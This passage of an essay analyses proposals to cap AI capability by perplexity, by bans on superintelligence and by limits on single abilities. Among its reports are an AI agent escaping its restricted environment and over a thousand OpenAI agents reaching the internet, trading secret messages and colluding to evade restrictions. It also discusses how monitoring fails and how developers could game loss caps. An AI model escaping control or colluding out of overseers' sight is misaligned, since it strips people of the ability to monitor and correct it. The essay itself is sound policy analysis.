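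Pachocki therefore asked developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal in full. Developers would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and a new limit would then apply. One possible milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expected chain-of-thought monitoring to become less reliable as loss fell, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested.

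Pachocki conceded several weaknesses. Each company measures loss on its own text, so the companies' figures are hardly comparable. Loss does not indicate which tasks a model can do. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. Nobody knows how low loss can go, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

Because the minimum loss is unknown, it is hard to judge how much a given fall matters. Suppose the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's text were 0.60. GPT-3.5 would then have been 0.39 above it, and GPT-4's improvement of 0.08 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error. A later model's fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would be smaller but would remove half of the avoidable error that was left. If the minimum were 0.30 instead, the same fall would remove only an eighth.

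The proposal also leaves open two of the three choices behind any human-level cap. It has no reference human, and its only domain is the text in the test, which for OpenAI is computer code. The third choice is how to combine results, and the proposal oddly averages over tokens, most of which may be easy to guess. Suppose that one token in 100 depends on understanding the program, and that a new model gives those tokens a probability of 50% where the old one gave them 1%. The new model's loss is lower by 0.01 × ln(50), or about 0.04. That is half the gap in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a model could achieve the same reduction by guessing variable names slightly better.

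### The sudden fall of 2026

OpenAI has long tested its models on its own code because it knows they could not have memorised that code from the internet. An OpenAI employee quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5* said colleagues joke that a model "is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is the single repository where some companies keep all their code.

METR examined the 13 models whose losses OpenAI had published. Its report, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would need roughly three to four years at the slower pace, or five or six months at the faster one, to get from a loss of 0.76 to the window where Pachocki expects new abilities.

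METR estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve came from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this but noted that OpenAI admits it has little test text.

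The forum user gw (2026) suggested an explanation for the fall in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and in 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. On this view, much of the fall was catching up, and the faster pace need not last. Anthropic's later figures give this some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, and METR thinks part of the difference is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat.

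Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index sped up when OpenAI's loss began falling faster, according to a METR note of 5 December. As a possible explanation, the note suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as pages of reasoning before an answer. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model hardly improves.

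The opposite mismatch occurred in the preceding years. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. By Epoch AI's figures, the models' scores on the capabilities index rose from about 126 to 152 over the same period. A regulator watching only the loss would have seen almost no progress from 2023 to 2025 and then a leap in 2026, whereas the index would have shown growth throughout, with a speed-up in 2024.

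Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact of a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. The tokenizer changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. That would raise the loss slightly and hide some of the improvement.

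### Limits "relative to people"

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the broader proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that believing people should stay in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Altman and Brockman set out two principles. The first, quoted in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and they wanted every leading developer to make the same commitment. They argued that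 the rules have to be shared so that careful companies do not fall behind. After an AI agent broke out of its restricted environment in September, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models for a time. Altman and Brockman said this had put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

They backed perplexity as the measure of progress, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". They thought the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to companies that didn't. They left it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, read the statement as a fancy way of saying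 there are no limits.

That is too harsh on the second principle, since a company that had to demonstrate safeguards before each step could be stuck at one threshold for years. It is fairer to the first, which has little content until someone chooses a number. The limit could also rise without any advance in safety. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits could increase as confidence in safety measures grows "and as human capabilities grow". If those capabilities include work done with AI assistants, the limit has the same loophole as a human baseline that lets people use AI.

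On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling instead for a speed limit on AI development. He said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Landymore reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. Such delays do not require comparing the model with people.

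### Kaplan's counterexamples

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's reply to the perplexity proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called Pachocki's article valuable and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He shared the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. He also called loss an excellent research tool, because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

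The main drawback is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The table shows Kaplan's examples, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), next to scores that Epoch AI published separately.

| Model | Loss | Index given by Kaplan | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
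| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Similar for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Similar for all three Sonnets | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Similar for all three Sonnets | 140 | 141.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well. The typical probability they give to the right token differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Yet o3 scores 22 points higher on Kaplan's index, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at the usual rate. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 is a reasoning model, so nearly all of this gain seems to have come after pretraining.

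GPT-4.5 is a stronger counterexample because it predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan compares each model only with others from the same company, so differences between companies' test texts do not affect his examples. His main examples also do not depend on his choice of index. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 runs from 143.9 to 148.9, well above those for GPT-4o (117.9 to 130.6) and GPT-4.5 (131.4 to 139.3). The rise from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet is less certain, since the interval for 3.6 includes 130, but the rise to 3.7 is clearer.

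Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning, and he asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's examples are therefore a strong argument against a limit on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose, and a weaker one against using loss as one of several limits. If a model had to keep its loss above 0.89 and its index below 145, the loss limit would rule out GPT-4.5 and the index limit would rule out o3.

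In a combined rule of this kind, loss would be useful mainly because a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before anyone has taught the model to use what it has learned. An unusually low loss could be a reason to hold the model back for extra tests, though a high loss would not show that the finished system was weak.

According to oaoage, Kaplan would instead track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer than loss to what people need to know to stay in control, but they are much harder to measure, and Kaplan describes the evidence so far as preliminary and circumstantial. He offered to share data with OpenAI and other developers, and to keep helping outside evaluators who audit their work.

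### Raising the loss on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its model's loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. A cap based on loss, like one based on benchmark scores, would give developers a reason to want a worse result, and it is easy to make a model predict badly.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it gives a probability of 0 to some tokens that do occur, but it could be arbitrarily capable in every other way. A developer could raise the loss more subtly by multiplying all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and giving the remaining 10% to a meaningless token that never appears in real text. This adds −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, to the loss, so a model at 0.68 would appear to be at 0.79. The developer's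 software could then ignore the meaningless token, and users would notice no difference.

An inspector with access to the model would probably catch that trick. It would be harder to object if a company left some kinds of text out of pretraining and added them later, since the line between pretraining and post-training is partly a matter of definition. Zach Stein-Perlman replied to Davidmanheim that a developer could surely raise perplexity easily, with only trivial harm to the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

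Even honest companies would get losses per token that aren't directly comparable, because they cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, so each has a total loss of 12. The first model cuts the passage into 15 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.8. The second cuts it into 20, so its loss per token is 0.6. A rule against losses per token below 0.7 would stop only the second model, although both predict the passage equally well.

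Davidmanheim raised this because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. He thought a common rule would start badly if competitors first had to explain why it was unfair to them. Several OpenAI employees answered that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that it is easy, since testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. If the passage has 60 characters, both models score 0.2.

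Agreeing on which text to test with is harder. If OpenAI gave its private code to every other company, those companies could train on it, and it would no longer be a fair test. If OpenAI kept the code to itself, nobody else could check its figures. An outside auditor could keep a secret collection of new text and test everyone's base models on it, but companies would have to give the auditor access to models they normally never release.

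### More reinforcement learning, and how much a cap would slow progress

The third drawback Kaplan sees is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make AI more capable. A company barred from building a better base model can still spend as much as it likes on improving the one it has. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for results, so it can teach the system to reach them by methods its developers did not intend. If this kind of training grew fastest under the cap, the cap could make AI harder to supervise at any given level of ability.

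Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a cap, using open-weight models. He collected 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured how well their base models predicted text written after their training data ended, adjusting for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss.

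For two models with equally good base models, the formula predicted a score 6.9 points higher for the one released a year later (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best scores among open models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period. So at a fixed loss, models improved about 52% as fast as the leading open models (6.9 / 13.3, interval 35% to 75%).

If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of AI progress. A gain of 40 points on the index would take about six years instead of three. Ivanov does not think this makes the cap useless, since half speed is better than full speed and might even be about right. But the cap would not be a ceiling, because the most capable AI allowed under it would keep improving every year.

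The formula accounts for 90% of the variation between the models, and the result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code or a mixture of other texts. This helps answer a common criticism of OpenAI's chart, that its newer models may predict code better only because OpenAI trained them on more of it. The estimate moved more when Ivanov made larger changes to the analysis, such as using only one developer's models, but 52% always stayed within the margin of error.

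Ivanov is not sure that the estimate applies to the leading companies, especially under an actual cap. Developers of the 19 models were free to improve both pretraining and post-training. If a cap prevented them from improving pretraining, they would put all their money and staff into post-training, and abilities might grow faster than 6.9 points a year. But post-training may give diminishing gains on a base model that never improves. Raschka describes pretraining as supplying a model's knowledge and post-training as giving it access to that knowledge, and a company may eventually run out of knowledge to make accessible. OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2 gained about 26 index points while their loss hardly changed, which suggests that this can take a long time.

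Stein-Perlman objects that researchers would also keep discovering better training methods under the cap. They could not use those methods to go below the limit, but they could save them, and AI could improve very suddenly when the limit moved or a rival outside the agreement stole them. He would rather limit computing power. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who prefers to limit perplexity, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power misses those gains, while a limit on loss covers the ones that improve prediction.

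### Where people fall on the scale

Altman and Brockman want limits set relative to people, and they suggest perplexity as the measure. Combining the two would require finding out how well people predict text.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments comparing people with language models. The first measured how often people correctly guessed the next token after reading the beginning of a passage. The second measured perplexity. Because nobody can state a probability for each of tens of thousands of possible tokens, the researchers showed people two candidates, asked how likely each was to be the real one, and calculated a perplexity from the answers. In both experiments, people did worse than even small language models, such as the Ada version of GPT-3.

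The participants had little practice at an unnatural task, so trained people might do somewhat better. But the result is not surprising, because predicting text well requires knowing many strangers' habits, which people rarely need to know. A programmer who understands exactly what a piece of code does may have no idea whether its author called a variable "count" or "total". A model trained on millions of programs can estimate how often people choose each name, and this kind of knowledge improves its score at every token.

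AI therefore passed human level at prediction years before it could do most skilled work. If developers applied "no better than people" literally to prediction, the limit would forbid GPT-3, a 2020 model that was far worse than an educated adult at mathematics, programming and almost any kind of paid work. It would also forbid every system in use today.

A regulator could try to place people on the scale indirectly, by finding the loss at which AI systems match human experts on other tests. But no single loss corresponds to that point. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimated experts' index score at about 145. By Kaplan's figures, o3 was above that level with a loss of 0.902, while GPT-4.5 was below it despite a lower loss of 0.876. The loss that matches experts would also change over time. If models at a fixed loss gain 6.9 points a year, a limit set at expert level would allow systems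 about 14 points above it two years later.

Perplexity therefore cannot tie OpenAI's proposed limits to human level. The limits could still work as a series of stopping points if developers set each one according to how well people could monitor the models at that stage. This is closer to what Pachocki proposed, although he put no number on the first limit. For models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, whose abilities he could not predict, he asked developers to agree on how to evaluate them by the time anyone first uses them.

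When OpenAI published its chart, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, made a similar point about the past. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear at which loss. People learned only after building the models that useful step-by-step reasoning came at about 0.91 and mathematical breakthroughs at about 0.76. A developer could stop at 0.70 out of caution, but could not know beforehand whether the dangerous abilities would appear later, at 0.69, or earlier, at 0.72.

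## Bans on surpassing all humans, and separate limits for separate abilities

Legislators and campaigners usually define the threshold in words rather than as a score. They describe an AI that surpasses people and ask governments to forbid it or prepare for it. Their wording still has to specify which people the AI is compared with, on how many tasks, and, if matching those people isn't enough, by what margin it must beat them.

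### The wording of the proposals

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, to oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, but did not say where the threshold should be. They did not propose a ban on AI that surpasses experts.

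Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants nobody to build such systems for now. He first argued this in 2023 in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) rejects the phrase "human level" because the abilities of both people and AI systems are too uneven for it. He instead defines "full AGI" as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can also learn new skills. He notes that no person could do this, though a large group of top experts might if merged into one mind. He uses "superintelligence" for AI that exceeds even their collective expertise.

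The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) on 22 October and gathered almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The call does not define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context below it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

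Two American bills define superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) in September 2025, applies the term only to an AI that works autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds people "across most domains or tasks", and may be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright ban. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, requires only that an AI match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill would separately ban any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A British bill also seeks a ban, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

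| Text | Which people | How many tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Experts | Most domains | Exceed |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly outperform |
| Aguirre, full AGI | Top experts | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Match or exceed |
| Aguirre, superintelligence | All human expertise combined | All domains | Far surpass |
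| Hawley and Blumenthal | Not specified | Most domains or tasks | Match or exceed |
| Sanders and Casar | Not specified | A broad range of domains or tasks | Match or exceed |

Neither bill specifies which human is the standard. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that AI takes almost five years to get from the level of an average person to that of top performers. A court could therefore move the start of the Sanders–Casar ban by almost five years by choosing one of those standards over the other.

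Sanders has also described his bill's target differently, calling superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human" in a post quoted by Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). An AI that only equals a typical person at many tasks meets the summary's definition but not his. The terms also vary between bills. According to BillTrack50, a Senate defence bill from July 2025 defines AGI, not superintelligence, as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

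### One jagged system under each wording

Suppose a regulator divides cognitive work into 20 domains and tests an AI called System R in each. It is better than everyone alive at mathematics and at breaking into computers. In 17 other domains it equals a typical professional. It fails completely at long-term memory, the last domain, because it forgets everything when a conversation ends.

| Wording | Does it cover System R? | Why |
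|---|---|---|
| Outperforms all humans at essentially all tasks | No | It does so in 2 domains of 20 |
| Exceeds experts in most domains | No | It only equals professionals in 17 |
| Matches top experts at essentially all tasks | No | The same 17 domains fall short |
| Matches people in most domains, works autonomously for long periods and can modify itself | Probably not | It needs all three traits, and forgetting makes long projects hard |
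| Matches people across a broad range of domains | Yes | It does so in 19 domains, if "people" means typical adults or professionals |
| Outperforms any human at any task | Yes | Either of its two strengths is enough |

The first wording does not cover System R, even though R could attack computer networks in ways that no human defender could match. Like a rule based on the lowest score, it might still not cover R even if R came to outperform everyone in every domain except memory.

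The last wording covers System R, but it would also forbid pocket calculators. Even with an exemption for simple devices, it would forbid chess engines and programs that predict the shapes of proteins, because they also outperform everyone at one task.

Counting tasks instead of domains can reverse a verdict. Memory is one of the regulator's 20 domains, but many ordinary jobs require people to remember what happened last week. If 60% of real tasks depend on lasting memory, System R matches people in 95% of domains but fails more than half of tasks. Both bills use the phrase "domains or tasks", which doesn't specify which one an inspector should count.

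The bills handle R's memory better than the other texts do, because both cover a system that people can "easily" modify to show the listed capabilities. If an engineer could give System R a workable memory by connecting it to a filing system, its poor memory would not exempt it. The developer and the regulator would then argue about what counts as easy.

Aguirre has a more principled reason for exempting calculators. He thinks the danger comes from combining three properties: high autonomy (acting with little oversight), high generality (a wide range of tasks) and high intelligence (skill at those tasks). A chess engine may find moves that no person could predict, but it will only ever play chess. A general system can surprise people both in what it tries to do and in how well it does it.

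System R has intelligence and generality, but its forgetfulness limits how long it can work alone. It would sit near the edge of Aguirre's danger zone, and a good filing system might compensate for the forgetfulness enough to move it inside. A program built only for computer intrusion would stay outside however skilled it became, because it would lack generality. Aguirre would still regulate such specialised systems in proportion to their risk. To systems that combine intelligence, generality and autonomy, he would apply strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless.

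### The drafters' reply

Most people who write such definitions mean to describe the outcome that a law or treaty should prevent, and do not expect an inspector to apply them. A separate rule prohibits specific actions by developers. Just as a speed limit can prevent deaths without mentioning them, a rule about training can prevent superintelligence without comparing any system with a person.

Several of these texts base their rules on computing power. Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a developer whose system took more than 10^26 operations to train would, whatever the system's abilities, have to submit it to government testing or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill uses its definition of superintelligence only later, when officials use the test results to tell Congress how close AI is to it. *An international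 treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) likewise limits computing power to stop AI that outperforms human reasoning.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long studied the danger of AI that people cannot control. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It treats unauthorised training above its computing limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the finished system could do. The researchers call their numbers best guesses and suggest that governments could settle such details outside the treaty, as countries did with inspections under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

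This is a good answer to the System R problem, and it also solves a problem of timing. A ban on *developing* a system needs a rule that inspectors can check during training. They can count computing operations at that stage, but nobody can compare a system with people until someone has built it.

But computing power is a poor measure of ability, because developers keep learning to do more with less. By Aguirre's own figures, the original GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations to produce one token, and he estimates that about seven tokens a second keeps pace with human thought. A cap that held GPT-4 to human speed would therefore allow a computer about 4 × 10^15 operations a second. A later model of similar quality needed only 3 × 10^14 operations a second to keep that pace, so the same computer could run it at about 13 times human speed.

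Someone has to keep lowering the number to hold ability constant, and the procedure may be slow. Hawley and Blumenthal would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of the systems that need testing, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it by resolution.

The drafters' reply does not help Sanders and Casar, because their definition is itself the rule. Under their bill, a company that built superintelligence would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", and people could go to prison for up to 20 years. A defendant would therefore have good reason to dispute what "a broad range" means. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress, but a narrower successor would also need to solve this problem of definition.

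### A separate limit for each dangerous ability

A regulator worried about attacks on computer networks could set one limit for hacking and another for help with biological weapons, without judging System R as a whole. Because she would not average the results, the system's poor memory could not offset a score above either limit. Abilities with no limit, such as chess and arithmetic, would be unrestricted, so calculators would be legal.

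The leading AI companies already organise their safety frameworks like this, with their own rules about which abilities require extra precautions. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it by giving novices (people with basic technical training) meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against what the novices could do with the tools available in 2021. Because the date is fixed, better AI assistants don't raise the human baseline.

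Testers can measure this kind of help by asking two groups of people without specialist skills to plan the acquisition of a weapon, giving only one group access to the model, and having graders score the plans. Anthropic ran such a trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections.

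A threshold of this kind depends on harm, not on whether AI outperforms anyone. A model that knows less than every working virologist could still cross it by explaining each step to someone who would otherwise have given up. People are still part of the test, as users whose results the AI improves. Other thresholds do refer to human ability. For example, Anthropic's 2025 framework included one for AI that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

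In the companies' frameworks, crossing a threshold usually triggers safeguards, not a ban. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards around hacking and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Restricting access may be enough if the danger is a criminal customer. It does less to address the danger that the AI itself acts against its developer's wishes, because the underlying model has the same abilities in both versions.

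The Sanders–Casar bill would cap separate abilities individually. It lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

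System R would probably break this rule because of its hacking, since the list also covers circumventing restrictions to break into computers. But a list of abilities also needs to set a level for each one. A poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs, so a literal ban on deception would apply to it. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this problem because it depends on whether the help is enough to let a novice succeed.

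Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that current models could hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, which are two of the traits it forbids. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Reason thinks it is debatable whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but has no such doubt that current models "automate" it.

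The sponsors might not mind if the bill covered the leading models, since they also want to pause advanced AI development. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from AI. To keep useful systems legal, developers would have to remove the forbidden traits and leave the rest. Sanders and Casar expect this to be possible, and their proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

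### Holding one ability down

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to weaken a single ability in a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of its gain over the previous model (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points). If a law had set the limit at 50%, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been far over it with or without the material.

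A likely reason is that breaking into software uses many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. A model that understands how a program handles memory can work out how to exploit it, even if it has never read a guide to hacking. Leaving out texts should work better for abilities that depend on particular facts, such as the steps for producing a certain toxin. Moonshot's result comes from one model, one test and one method, so it does not show how far a company could reduce hacking ability if it accepted losing some programming ability.

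Moonshot also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, on 4 November. Anyone with enough hardware and skill can now add the missing material and continue the training. A limit on models released this way has to account for what other people could easily add. The two American bills try to do this with their wording about modification.

Claude Mythos Preview shows the opposite problem, an ability that arrives early. In April 2026 Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning software flaws into working attacks, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

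A regulator who relied on the trend would have expected that level of skill around November, when the model would already have been in use for more than half a year. Separate tests for each ability can catch such a jump even if an overall score barely moves. Epoch's finding also suggests that "hacking" is too broad a category. A limit based on finding flaws might have missed the jump, and an average of finding and exploiting them would have shown only part of it.

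### What separate limits miss

Separate limits do not account for how abilities combine in a dangerous project. Suppose a plot has four steps, each depending on a different ability, and the law caps an AI's success rate at 85% for each kind of step. If the steps are independent, a system that succeeds at each step 60% of the time completes the plot about 13% of the time. An improved version that succeeds at each step 80% of the time is still under every limit, but it completes the plot about 41% of the time, roughly three times as often.

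Lower limits would reduce this risk but would also forbid more harmless work. Regulators could instead test whole projects, since a plot that needs four abilities is a task that a system can be tested on. They would have to think of the plot first and run the test in simulation. Aguirre's three properties and the three traits in Hawley and Blumenthal's definition are another way to cover combinations of abilities, because they describe features that many dangerous plans would share.

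Lists also omit what their writers didn't foresee. Aguirre points out that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict text and that it developed many abilities its trainers neither intended nor predicted. A list written before such training will reflect the dangers people knew about then. A regulator might well leave out mathematics, for example, because it seems harmless. But modern encryption depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve, so System R's better-than-human mathematics could threaten banks and private messages even if the law kept its hacking below the limit.

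Some dangers also come from groups of systems. In July 2026 the public learned that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet. They had exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. Testing each agent separately for hacking or deception would not have measured how well a thousand of them could cooperate.

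Of the wordings discussed here, only those based on the final harm cover both combinations of abilities and unforeseen ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft and the second half of Sanders and Casar's definition take this approach. An AI able to disempower humanity would fall under them, whichever abilities it used. But no laboratory can safely test whether an AI could do this, and finding out in the real world would be too late. Regulators would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, so they would again have to decide which abilities to measure. Kaplan calls for tracking several measures at once, including how well a model can evade monitoring, which would give regulators more information than a list of dangerous subjects. A limit on computing power needs no list, which is one reason the drafters rely on it even though what a given amount of computing power can produce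 changes quickly.
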